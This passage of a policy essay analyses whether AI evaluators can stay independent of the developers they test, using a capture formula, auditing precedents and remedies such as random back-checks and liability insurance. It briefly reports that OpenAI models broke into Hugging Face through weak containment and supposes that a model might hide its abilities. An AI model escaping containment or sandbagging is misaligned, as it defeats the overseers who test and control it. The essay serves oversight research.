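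Rotation can also be staggered. If an organisation with six people inside a developer replaced two of them each year, each person would stay for three years and four of the six would always have at least a year's experience. The current engagements at OpenAI are too short for such a schedule, and the evaluators there have more reason to worry about whether they will be invited back than about staying too long.

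## Can an evaluator be captured without a bribe?

An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften a report even though nobody has offered it anything, and the developer may not know. Some pressures of this kind fit the formula for the capture threshold, B* = (r + pL)/t, because they change what the evaluator gains or loses by reporting a hazard. Others don't fit because they keep the evaluator from finding the hazard at all, and the formula gives only the price of hiding a finding.

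### Fear of losing access

Fear of losing access lowers r, just as fear of losing contracts does. Suppose access to the developer's models is worth $10 million to the evaluator in the running example, because of the grants, reputation and research that depend on it. The price of silence falls to zero once the evaluator thinks a harsh report makes exclusion 20 percentage points more likely. Only the evaluator's belief matters, so a developer that would never retaliate still benefits if evaluators suspect it might.

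An evaluator can also avoid the risk by choosing a safer question to study. The formula then shows no problem, because nobody has suppressed anything. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* discusses Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry's computers feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them.

The paper examined twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. This result follows in part from how the paper scores independence, since an evaluator that needs a provider's approval to continue cannot score well. But the scoring is useful for distinguishing kinds of support. A philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own while it lasts, but a company's free credits count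 only partly, because the company can withdraw them.

An evaluator hosted by several companies has less to fear from any one of them. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR eleven days after METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an early-warning threshold. This is weak evidence that criticizing one company doesn't deter others, because OpenAI may not mind criticism of a rival and had probably been negotiating with METR for some time.

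### Hopes of a job

When a developer does an evaluator a favour by offering them a job, it gets an employee in return. If it would have paid someone else a similar salary anyway, the favour costs it very little, while the evaluator may gain a lot. The transfer efficiency t can then be well above 1.

The offer also goes to a person, who has less to lose than an organisation. Suppose a tester who earns $200,000 hopes to earn $800,000 at the developer. Five years of the extra pay are worth about $2.2 million to her today. If exposure would cost her $1 million in later earnings, a one-in-ten chance of exposure is an expected loss of only $100,000. Because she can soften a report on her own, the $20 million her employer would lose is a poor guide to the report's price.

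Research on the "revolving door" between regulators and industry gives mixed results. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied American patent examiners who left to work for firms that file patent applications. Before leaving, these examiners granted roughly 15% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that they were keeping their options open rather than acting on a bargain with a particular employer. Other inventors later cited the extra patents less often, a sign that the patents were weaker.

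deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found nearly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Where more of the lawyers on a case later left for private practice, the outcome was tougher on average. The Commission recovered a larger share of the losses, for example, and was more likely to go after the chief executive. Law firms want to hire people who have shown that they can fight a case. There were still some signs of leniency in subgroups, such as lawyers based in Washington.

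The SEC lawyers were hoping for jobs with law firms, not with the companies they were suing. Credit analysts, however, often move to companies they rate. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared such analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before they left, the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of other companies.

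AI evaluation is closer to credit rating in this respect, because an evaluator's most likely future employer is often the developer under evaluation. But developers also hire people to find faults in their models, so a tester who publishes a clever break-in may improve her job prospects. If the finding raises her expected earnings elsewhere by $1 million and lowers her expected earnings from the developer by $500,000, r is plus $500,000. A positive r is most likely for striking findings that others can reproduce. A cautious judgement that a company's safeguards are inadequate demonstrates little skill and may annoy the people who hire.

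### Shared funders

Evaluators disagree about whether developers should pay them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair compensation, using larger, well-established industries as its model. METR accepts no money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations. An evaluator funded by donations depends on its donors instead of its clients, and those donors may own part of a developer.

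A grant of $3 million a year is worth $27 million today if it continues indefinitely. If the evaluator thinks a harsh report makes losing the grant 5 percentage points more likely, the bribe needed to buy its silence falls from $4 million to $1.3 million, even though the donor has said nothing and may not care what the report says.

Donors also influence which evaluators exist. A donor that prefers polite critics can fund them for years without reacting to any particular report. No report then affects anyone's income, so r is zero, but the field may still come to consist mostly of evaluators the donor likes.

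Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that something like this has happened. He traces links from many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations to AI companies through wealthy investors, the charities those investors fund, and staff who have worked for more than one of these groups. His charts show that connections exist but don't show that they influenced anyone. He made the charts with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes.

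It is also unclear which way any influence would push evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and worries a great deal about AI catastrophe. Evaluators who share that worry could exaggerate catastrophic risks as easily as play them down. They may also neglect harms that interest their donors less.

### Friends and a shared outlook

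Friendship fits the formula fairly well. A tester who dreads hurting a friend suffers personally for an honest report, which lowers r, and favours between friends are easier to hide and to trust, which raises t. In *Do School Ties Between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?*, Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) found that auditors in China were more likely to approve a client's accounts if they had attended the same university as its executives, especially when the client was in financial trouble. Those clients were also more likely to correct their profits downwards later, so the approvals probably weren't just a result of the auditors understanding the business better.

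A shared outlook is harder to include in the formula, because the evaluator sincerely believes the favourable report. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), James Kwak suggests that American financial regulators sided with banks partly because they identified with bankers, admired them and moved in the same circles.

It may take very little to create such a bias. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged a company's accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules, even though there was no real client from whom they could hope to win a contract.

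A heavier penalty does little to reduce this kind of bias, because people don't expect to be exposed for an opinion they honestly hold. The bias can affect judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous. In its autumn study of Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted "had multiple plausible interpretations". An evaluator from a different background might have read the same material differently, which is a reason to choose a second evaluator from outside the first one's social and professional circle.

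### Evidence the developer selects

An honest evaluator with no ties to the developer can still mislead the public if it sees only what the developer chooses to show. Suppose a developer has run ten internal tests, two of which gave alarming results, and the evaluator has time to review five. If the evaluator picks the five at random from a complete list, it has a 78% chance of seeing at least one alarming result. If the developer picks them, it can leave out both alarming results.

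METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report shows the problem in a mild form. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence in the report, but not whether Anthropic had left anything out.

The dispute over FrontierMath was about who controlled the test. Epoch AI, a research institute, released this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when other models solved under 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch's contract had forbidden it to disclose this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

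OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It could see the problems and all their solutions except for about 50 that Epoch planned to hold back. According to Epoch, OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on this material. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the institute had made a mistake by not being more open. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because its own testing may have used a different version of the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

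Epoch did not hide a bad result in return for money, so there is no bribe to enter into the formula. OpenAI's funding gave the company the ability to game the test, and the secrecy clause kept readers from taking that possibility into account. Disclosure on the first day would have let readers do so, but OpenAI would still have been able to game the test.

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking visitors to its website to compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Although the public did the judging, some developers could still select their results by privately testing many variants and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before its Llama 4 release.

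Choosing the best-scoring of many variants raises a developer's score through luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good, and chance typically moves a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the best score will be about 20 points above the variant's true level on average. New votes after the release would gradually remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of tuning a model to voters' taste. The Llama 4 variant that Meta submitted ranked second in April 2025, while the version it released for download ranked 32nd.

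Arena replied that its policy was public and open to any developer, and that helping developers find the version people prefer was not unfair. Many of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer, and had their own interest in the dispute, but neither side's motives affect the arithmetic. Each published score could be an accurate count of the votes, so a back-check would reveal no error. The remedy is to publish the score of every variant tested, or at least how many there were.

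Developers also get to comment on an evaluator's draft, which gives them a chance to change the evaluator's interpretation without changing the evidence. Rohit Krishnan simulated this exchange with AI models in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. In 150 invented cases about purchasing, access permissions and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses, one model defended a decision and another audited it. Krishnan wrote every case so that the evidence fell slightly short of what the rules required. The auditor gave a private first verdict, the defending model usually got to respond, and the auditor then gave its final verdict.

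In one case in eight, the auditor first objected but then approved the decision, often with caveats, although the defending model's response contained no new evidence. In one of these exchanges, the defending model admitted the gap and suggested that disclosure and later testing would address it. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and to ignore confidence and polish cut the rate from 12% to 4%. The auditor never wrongly approved a decision in 25 cases where the defending model could not respond.

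Those 25 cases are a small sample. If auditors wrongly approved 12% of decisions with or without a response, they would still have a 4% chance of making no errors in 25 cases. The design also counts every change to approval without new evidence as a mistake, because no case deserved approval. Real evaluators sometimes misread the evidence, and the developer's explanation corrects them. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, made minor changes to their wording and methodology after Anthropic's comments. A simulation with AI auditors also can't show how often people would give in.

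It does show that persuasion can be enough, since the AI auditor had no career, friends or contract to protect. Krishnan considers a rule under which an auditor that has called a claim unsupported may approve it only after receiving new evidence or explaining why the claim no longer matters. He thinks this may be too strict, because it can be hard to say what counts as new evidence. A milder version for human evaluators would be to publish the first verdict next to the final one, with the reason for each change.

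### The dispute over METR's independence

METR faces most of these pressures at once at Anthropic, and Gyges concludes that it cannot be a meaningful check on the company. Part of the evidence comes from METR, which has stated that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably fail such a test.

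METR's own test is less strict. METR asks staff to write down any conflict in full and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading it. It promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Bak-Coleman uses this test to criticize METR, asking how people would feel if evaluators of oil companies had similar ties to that industry. The comparison is fair for public trust, but oil companies have never had a shortage of outside experts, while most people who understand frontier AI have worked with or near its developers.

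METR refuses payment from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its funders include foundations, individuals and the British AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

METR accepts large amounts of free use of AI companies' models, measured in tokens. Gyges objects that tokens are what these companies sell and that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars, though Gyges doesn't suspect METR of reselling them. Their value to METR is the research it could not do without them, which it would lose if a developer cut off its access.

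Gyges also traces METR's funding back to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and Gyges reports that METR has since received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits having no proof. Without that suspicion, the link is indirect and of a kind that is common in a small field.

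A simpler objection is that the evaluator is much smaller than the developer. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

The critics' case is strongest on social ties, which METR concedes, and weakest on the RAND grant. METR has contradicted Anthropic in public and listed what Anthropic redacted, which is evidence against simple capture. But the financial stakes are very high. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its autumn study. Gyges calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar business, and a report that lowered such a valuation by a thousandth would cost its owners $1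 billion, twenty times the stake in the running example. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be cheap, and METR would no longer decide for itself how a reasonable person would see it.

### The Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September 2026, six days after the first promises of employee-like access. The letter sets five conditions:

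1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. No frontier company should own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no reward should depend on their findings. They should disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
2. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
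3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company should have only a limited time to make redactions, and only for purposes such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions or reasonable choices of method.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with staff, but not customers' sensitive data.

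The first condition seems to rule out Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic, since Accenture is also one of Anthropic's major customers. The fifth would stop a developer from choosing the evidence, but it would also put evaluators in daily contact with the people they assess, which makes friendship and a shared outlook more likely. The second condition reduces that risk only if the organisations think differently. The fourth forbids retaliation in general and mentions lawsuits and funding, but it doesn't guarantee a critical evaluator access to the next model.

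Evaluators wrote these conditions for their own profession. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and more than 200 people have signed the letter. The signatories admit that embedded evaluation cannot meet every need for oversight, and they want companies to give other researchers access too.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The letter offers AEF-1, which the Forum published in December 2025, as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. Its 19 or so pages include a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises it, AEF-1 asks for these things:

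- enough technical access, which means at least open-ended questions to the model and ideally a view of its internal workings
- enough computing power for exploratory tests, and enough time to be thorough
- the evaluator's control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

Section 2.2 adds that the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly.

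Bak-Coleman thinks the conflict-of-interest rules have many loopholes. The checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites a METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the autumn study. METR disclosed the talks but correctly answered no on the checklist. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

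The wording supports him on this point. The general duty in section 2.4 could cover a pending job offer, but it lets the evaluator decide whether the offer counts as a conflict. A specific question would remove that discretion and would be easy to add.

He also objects that section 2.2 mentions only the developer under evaluation, not its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar the work. There is no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But a competitor that did control an evaluator would want a harsh report, and rules designed to detect only leniency would miss that.

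In Bak-Coleman's satire, an evaluator gives his shares in a developer to his sister before he starts to evaluate it. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would reveal this, so disclosure would again depend on the general duty. The same goes for donors with stakes in AI companies, whom he would also like disclosed. This gap is more serious than the one about siblings, because a large donor can influence a whole organisation and several evaluators may have the same donor.

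His objection about future access is the hardest to address by rewriting the standard. Nearly every evaluator wants to be invited back, so nearly all would give the same answer to a question about it. Only a change in who controls access would remove the pressure, for example a law or a common fund that assigned evaluators to developers.

People involved in the project answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1. He published a detailed criticism of the standard on 3 December, and the Forum does not seem to have replied to it publicly yet.

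More disclosure might not help much by itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

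Two American heart associations require more than disclosure. Under their rules, which Bak-Coleman cites, an expert with ties to a company may join the discussion of its products but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule. Someone discussing a job with the developer could still run tests and explain the data, but colleagues without such ties would decide how dangerous the model is.

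## Who checks the evaluators?

A rule that bars staff with conflicts of interest from voting on a verdict is useful only if someone notices when they break it and they then have something to lose. The formula for the capture threshold represents these conditions with p, the chance that a suppressed finding is discovered, and L, what the evaluator then loses.

In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Kofman and Lawarrée show how a principal can use an honest checker sparingly. In their model, shareholders want to check on a manager who knows more about the firm than they do. They can use an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may take the manager's bribe, or an external auditor, who is expensive but never takes bribes. The best contract may therefore send the external auditor at random, so that the manager and the internal auditor can't be sure a deal between them will stay hidden.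 In AI, an embedded evaluator could serve as the internal auditor and a government team as the external one.

Kofman and Lawarrée also find that maximum deterrence is not the best policy, even if there is no limit on punishment, because a harsher penalty for the manager invites a bigger bribe. By contrast, in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) model random audits of people who may lie to obtain benefits or credit. They find that a heavier penalty can only help, but nobody in their model can bribe an auditor.

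### How often to check

The capture threshold also gives a back-check rate for the running example. If the developer faces no penalty of its own, B* has to exceed V, which means that

p > (tV − r)/L.

In the example, tV is $25 million and r is zero. If L is $20 million, p would have to exceed 125%, so no amount of checking is enough. If L is $50 million, any p above 50% is enough. The table also shows the effect of adding a $10 million reward for reporting the hazard.

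| Evaluator's loss on detection (L) | p needed without a reward | p needed with a $10 million reward |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Impossible | 75% |
| $30 million | 83% | 50% |
| $50 million | 50% | 30% |
| $100 million | 25% | 15% |
| $250 million | 10% | 6% |

The regulator has to re-examine a larger share of reports than p implies, because back-checkers also miss hazards. Suppose they find a hidden hazard 70% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that it comes to light some other way. With L at $50 million, the regulator then has to re-examine about 64% of clean reports. If back-checkers find fewer than 44% of hidden hazards, even re-examining every clean report isn't enough.

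Back-checks cost much less than rewards. If each back-check costs $1 million and four in five evaluations produce a clean report, re-examining 64% of the clean reports costs about $500,000 per evaluation. With the same $50 million at risk, stopping the deal with a reward alone would cost about $4 million per evaluation.

The regulator has to keep checking even when the checks find nothing. If back-checks keep every evaluator honest, the regulator could save money by quietly skipping them. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) points out that random audits are especially hard to enforce, because it is extremely difficult to tell whether the principal (here, the regulator) is sticking to the plan. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show that if the principal cannot commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise may be useless, and even very stiff penalties for fraud don't make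 auditing worthwhile. An AI regulator could make its commitment visible by publishing the back-check rate and holding a public draw to choose which reports to check.

### Why evaluators have little to lose

An evaluator with $10 million in the bank that is fined $50 million can pay only $10 million before it goes out of business. If it loses its licence, it also loses its future profits, but if a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, it needs to earn about $5.6 million a year for those profits to be worth $50 million.

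A non-profit has no owners who would lose those profits. Its staff would lose their jobs, but people who can evaluate frontier models are scarce and may find better-paid work elsewhere, unless the scandal damages their reputations. Its donors would lose an organisation they value, but they don't decide what goes into a report.

Large firms have more to lose, but the individuals responsible may not. The American audit regulator fined Scott Marcello, formerly head of auditing at the accounting firm KPMG, $100,000 for failing to supervise staff who used stolen information (PCAOB, 2022). It was the largest fine the regulator had imposed on an individual in a settled case. In the running example, someone with only $100,000 to lose would accept a $200,000 bribe even if exposure were certain.

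A back-check also has to prove that the evaluator hid the hazard, because the evaluator can claim to have missed it. If that excuse works half the time, a $50 million loss deters no more than a $25 million loss would, and no amount of checking is enough. The checker therefore needs the original test logs. The evaluator could deposit a sealed copy with the regulator as it runs each test, before it knows whether anyone will re-examine the report.

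### How a hidden hazard comes to light

A careless restaurant inspection may come to light when diners fall ill. Incidents can likewise expose poor evaluations of AI models whose faults are frequent and fairly harmless, but they are much less useful for rare catastrophes. If a hidden hazard has a 1% chance of causing an incident that exposes it, L has to exceed $2.5 billion, and the penalty comes after the disaster.

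Near misses are more helpful. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face because of weakened safeguards and poor containment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in his AI Frontiers essay that the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures. A regulator that learned of every near miss could compare them with evaluators' reports. But near misses don't reveal every kind of hazard, and a model that hides its abilities may give no warning.

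Publishing methods and data lets outsiders repeat the tests. If twenty outside teams each have an independent 3% chance of finding a hidden hazard, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Outsiders can find the hazard before it causes a disaster, but usually only after the model's release, and not at all if the developer uses the model only internally. Some methods are too dangerous to publish, such as a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely reveals whether an evaluator softened or withheld negative findings.

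Repeat testing by a public body is the most promising check for catastrophic hazards, because the body can run the tests before release and without publishing them. The check depends on the developer supplying the same model that the first evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

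Whistleblowers have an advantage over all these methods because they may know that someone hid a finding on purpose. They can also report pressure to soften a judgement, which leaves no trace in the test logs. If each of six people on an evaluation team has an independent 5% chance of reporting a suppressed hazard, the chance that at least one does is 26%. A corrupt team leader will therefore tell as few people as possible, since the chance falls to about 10% if only two know. Giving every team member access to all the logs would make the secret harder to keep, and so would a protected way to report to someone outside the organisation.

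### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. The government would have the final say on the body's standards. In the meantime, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good AI audits are. Desai also calls for independent quality review of evaluators and, where appropriate, accreditation.

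The proposed body is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB inspects the largest American accounting firms every year by checking some of their audits for faults. It keeps secret which audits it has chosen until shortly before each inspection, so firms can't tidy up their files.

There is some evidence that these inspections work. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments had kept its inspectors out. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls. But countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways that affect audits.

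Six former members of the board have also told Congress that inspections significantly improved audits, according to Thomson Reuters, though they were defending their own record. Inspectors have recently found fewer faults. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* refers to declines in 2024 and 2025, based on preliminary results, and Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports better results at the six largest firms. This is weak evidence that audits improved, because inspectors would also find fewer faults if they became more lenient or if firms learned in advance which audits would be inspected.

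### The leaked inspection lists

KPMG learned which audits the PCAOB would inspect. In 2014 inspectors criticised its audits about twice as often as those of its competitors, and the firm began hiring people from the PCAOB. One of them, Brian Sweet, joined in 2015. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* draws on his testimony to describe his first week. Senior colleagues questioned him about inspection plans over lunch on his first day, and on the second his boss's boss told him to remember who paid his salary. On the fourth day he admitted that he had taken PCAOB documents with him, and his new boss, Thomas Whittle, came to his office that evening to ask for the list of audits to be inspected.

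*Former KPMG Executive Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, recounts what happened next. In 2016 Jeffrey Wada, who led inspections at the PCAOB, told a KPMG employee which audits had been selected for some of that year's inspections, and the information reached David Middendorf, who was in charge of audit quality at the firm. Middendorf, Whittle and others secretly reviewed the selected audits again, improved the paperwork and sometimes did work the original auditors had left out. They agreed to keep this within a "circle of trust" and gave other partners a false explanation. In 2017 Wada, who had been passed over for promotion at the PCAOB, leaked that year's list and sent his CV with it, hoping for a job at KPMG.

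The scheme ended that year when a KPMG partner received early notice that her audit was on the list and reported it. Her whistleblowing exposed what the official system had missed for two years, even though the people involved had tried to limit who knew.

Not all of the penalties lasted. KPMG paid $50 million in a 2019 settlement that also covered cheating on internal exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. But in 2022 an appeals court held in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire fraud law. By March 2024 the courts had thrown out the convictions of several people in the scheme, and prosecutors had dropped the charges against Middendorf and Wada, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud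 Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). The threat of punishment deters people less when they expect the courts to overturn it.

A similar leak would badly weaken the AI evaluation design above. If an evaluator with $50 million to lose knew in advance which 64% of clean reports the regulator would re-examine, it could hide hazards in the other 36% with only a 10% risk of exposure. The bribe needed to keep it silent on those reports would fall to $10 million, which a developer with $50 million at stake would willingly pay. Drawing the reports for re-examination only after evaluators have filed them would prevent this, and sealed logs would prevent anyone from improving the evidence afterwards.

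Kofman and Lawarree acknowledged in 1996 that their earlier model assumes the external auditor is honest. That assumption failed in the KPMG case, which involved a PCAOB inspector who wanted a better job. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and evaluators. The KPMG case suggests that people who move between evaluators and their overseer should have one too.

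Politicians can also weaken an overseer without bribing anyone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints and removes the PCAOB's members and approves its budget and standards. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, forced out the head of the PCAOB, according to Ho's *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates*. In January 2026, a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the firms the PCAOB inspects, became the new head (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, according to The Trusted Professional's *SEC Cuts PCAOB Funding by 9.4%*.

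In the months that followed, the PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026) and relaxed its quality-control standard for audit firms (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, 2026). None of this proves capture. A former auditor knows the work, the old standard may have been too burdensome, and the PCAOB added five enforcement units in November, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, 2026). But the budget debate did show the temptation to stop checking. According to the budget statement, if more audit faults had justified a bigger budget, fewer faults should justify a smaller one. The same reasoning would justify cutting the budget of an AI overseer whose back-checks had kept evaluators honest.

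### Public or private evaluators?

A government could also do some of the evaluation itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and derived a three-step method for deciding who should audit what:

1. Consider the industry. Independence matters more if the risks are severe, uncertain and likely to harm outsiders, if claims about safety are expensive to verify, or if auditors need to see sensitive information.
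2. Consider how much auditing the industry needs. A large market with many companies needs plenty of auditors who can work quickly, which favours private firms. A public body can cope more easily with a few large companies.
3. Consider the type of audit. The first two steps may point to a public body for one task and a private firm for another.

For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could examine company governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary use of the model. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this work.

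Stein and colleagues also divide an audit into three tasks: designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In the nuclear cybersecurity audits they describe, public bodies and the plant's own staff collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it. The same division could suit AI because judgements are easier to slant than logs. A private evaluator could run the break-in tests and hand over the logs, and a public body could decide how serious the risk is. A developer that wanted a more lenient judgement would then have to influence the public body, though it could still bribe the evaluator to hide the logs.

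The study compares how industries arrange their audits but doesn't measure how well the audits work. It assumes that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the risks, so it can't show that public auditors are harder to corrupt. Public bodies don't need to win clients, which removes one important way to corrupt them, but their staff may still want jobs in the industry, as Wada did.

### Making the assessor pay for accidents

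Weil would solve the problem by requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer, set a price and pay for the harm if it had misjudged the risk. It could hire the same specialists that an IVO would, and could refuse to continue the policy until the developer fixed a fault. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers had enough money, which takes much less knowledge of AI than supervising evaluators.

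He cites Underwriters Laboratories, a product-safety certifier that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was safe. He also cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate vehicles.

The insurer loses money when an accident happens, whether or not anyone discovers that it ignored a warning. If a hazard has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage while the policy runs, an insurer that covers all the damage loses $50 million on average by overlooking it. To capture the insurer, a secret payment would have to be worth at least that much to it, which would cost the developer $100 million if half of it were wasted. The developer could instead pay a premium about $50 million higher. The scheme is meant to work this way, so that the developer bears the cost of the risk.

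The insurer also has a financial reason to check its evaluators. With $50 million at stake, a $1 million back-check that finds 70% of hidden hazards is worthwhile if more than about 3% of clean reports conceal a hazard. A regulator doesn't lose money when it skips a check, so it needs a rule that requires checks.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work unless the law holds developers liable, since insurers would otherwise have nothing to pay. A post from the Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers improve safety mainly where their customers had too little reason to be careful. For example, a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood benefits when one house becomes less likely to set fire to the next.

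The most serious objection is that nobody can insure the worst catastrophes. If a hazard has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss to society is $1 billion. But an insurer with $2 billion of capital can lose at most $2 billion, so ignoring the hazard costs it only $2 million on average. The evaluator in the running example has the same expected loss, and buying the insurer's silence would cost the same $4 million. Weil accepts the general point, writing that for such risks insurers would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor".

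He proposes several remedies. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and public oversight would remain for risks that the premium doesn't cover. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that shared liability would also lead rival developers to monitor one another, since each would pay for the others' mistakes.

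Other proposals would raise more money before a catastrophe happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up cash as collateral and receive regular payments from the developer as long as no catastrophe occurs. Trout (2024) suggests a compulsory government fee on each large training run, based on its risk. But the losses from a catastrophe as costly as Covid-19, which Weil estimates cost the United States alone $16 trillion, would exceed any private fund.

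Insurers also have little data on AI accidents, and some are withdrawing. *The coverage gap* reports that Verisk, which writes standard American insurance policies, published wording in January that lets insurers exclude generative AI. Insurers are cautious partly because many businesses depend on the same few models, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that they could charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess. Another AI Frontiers essay describes how the US Treasury already asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack. The Treasury could do the same for an AI disaster.

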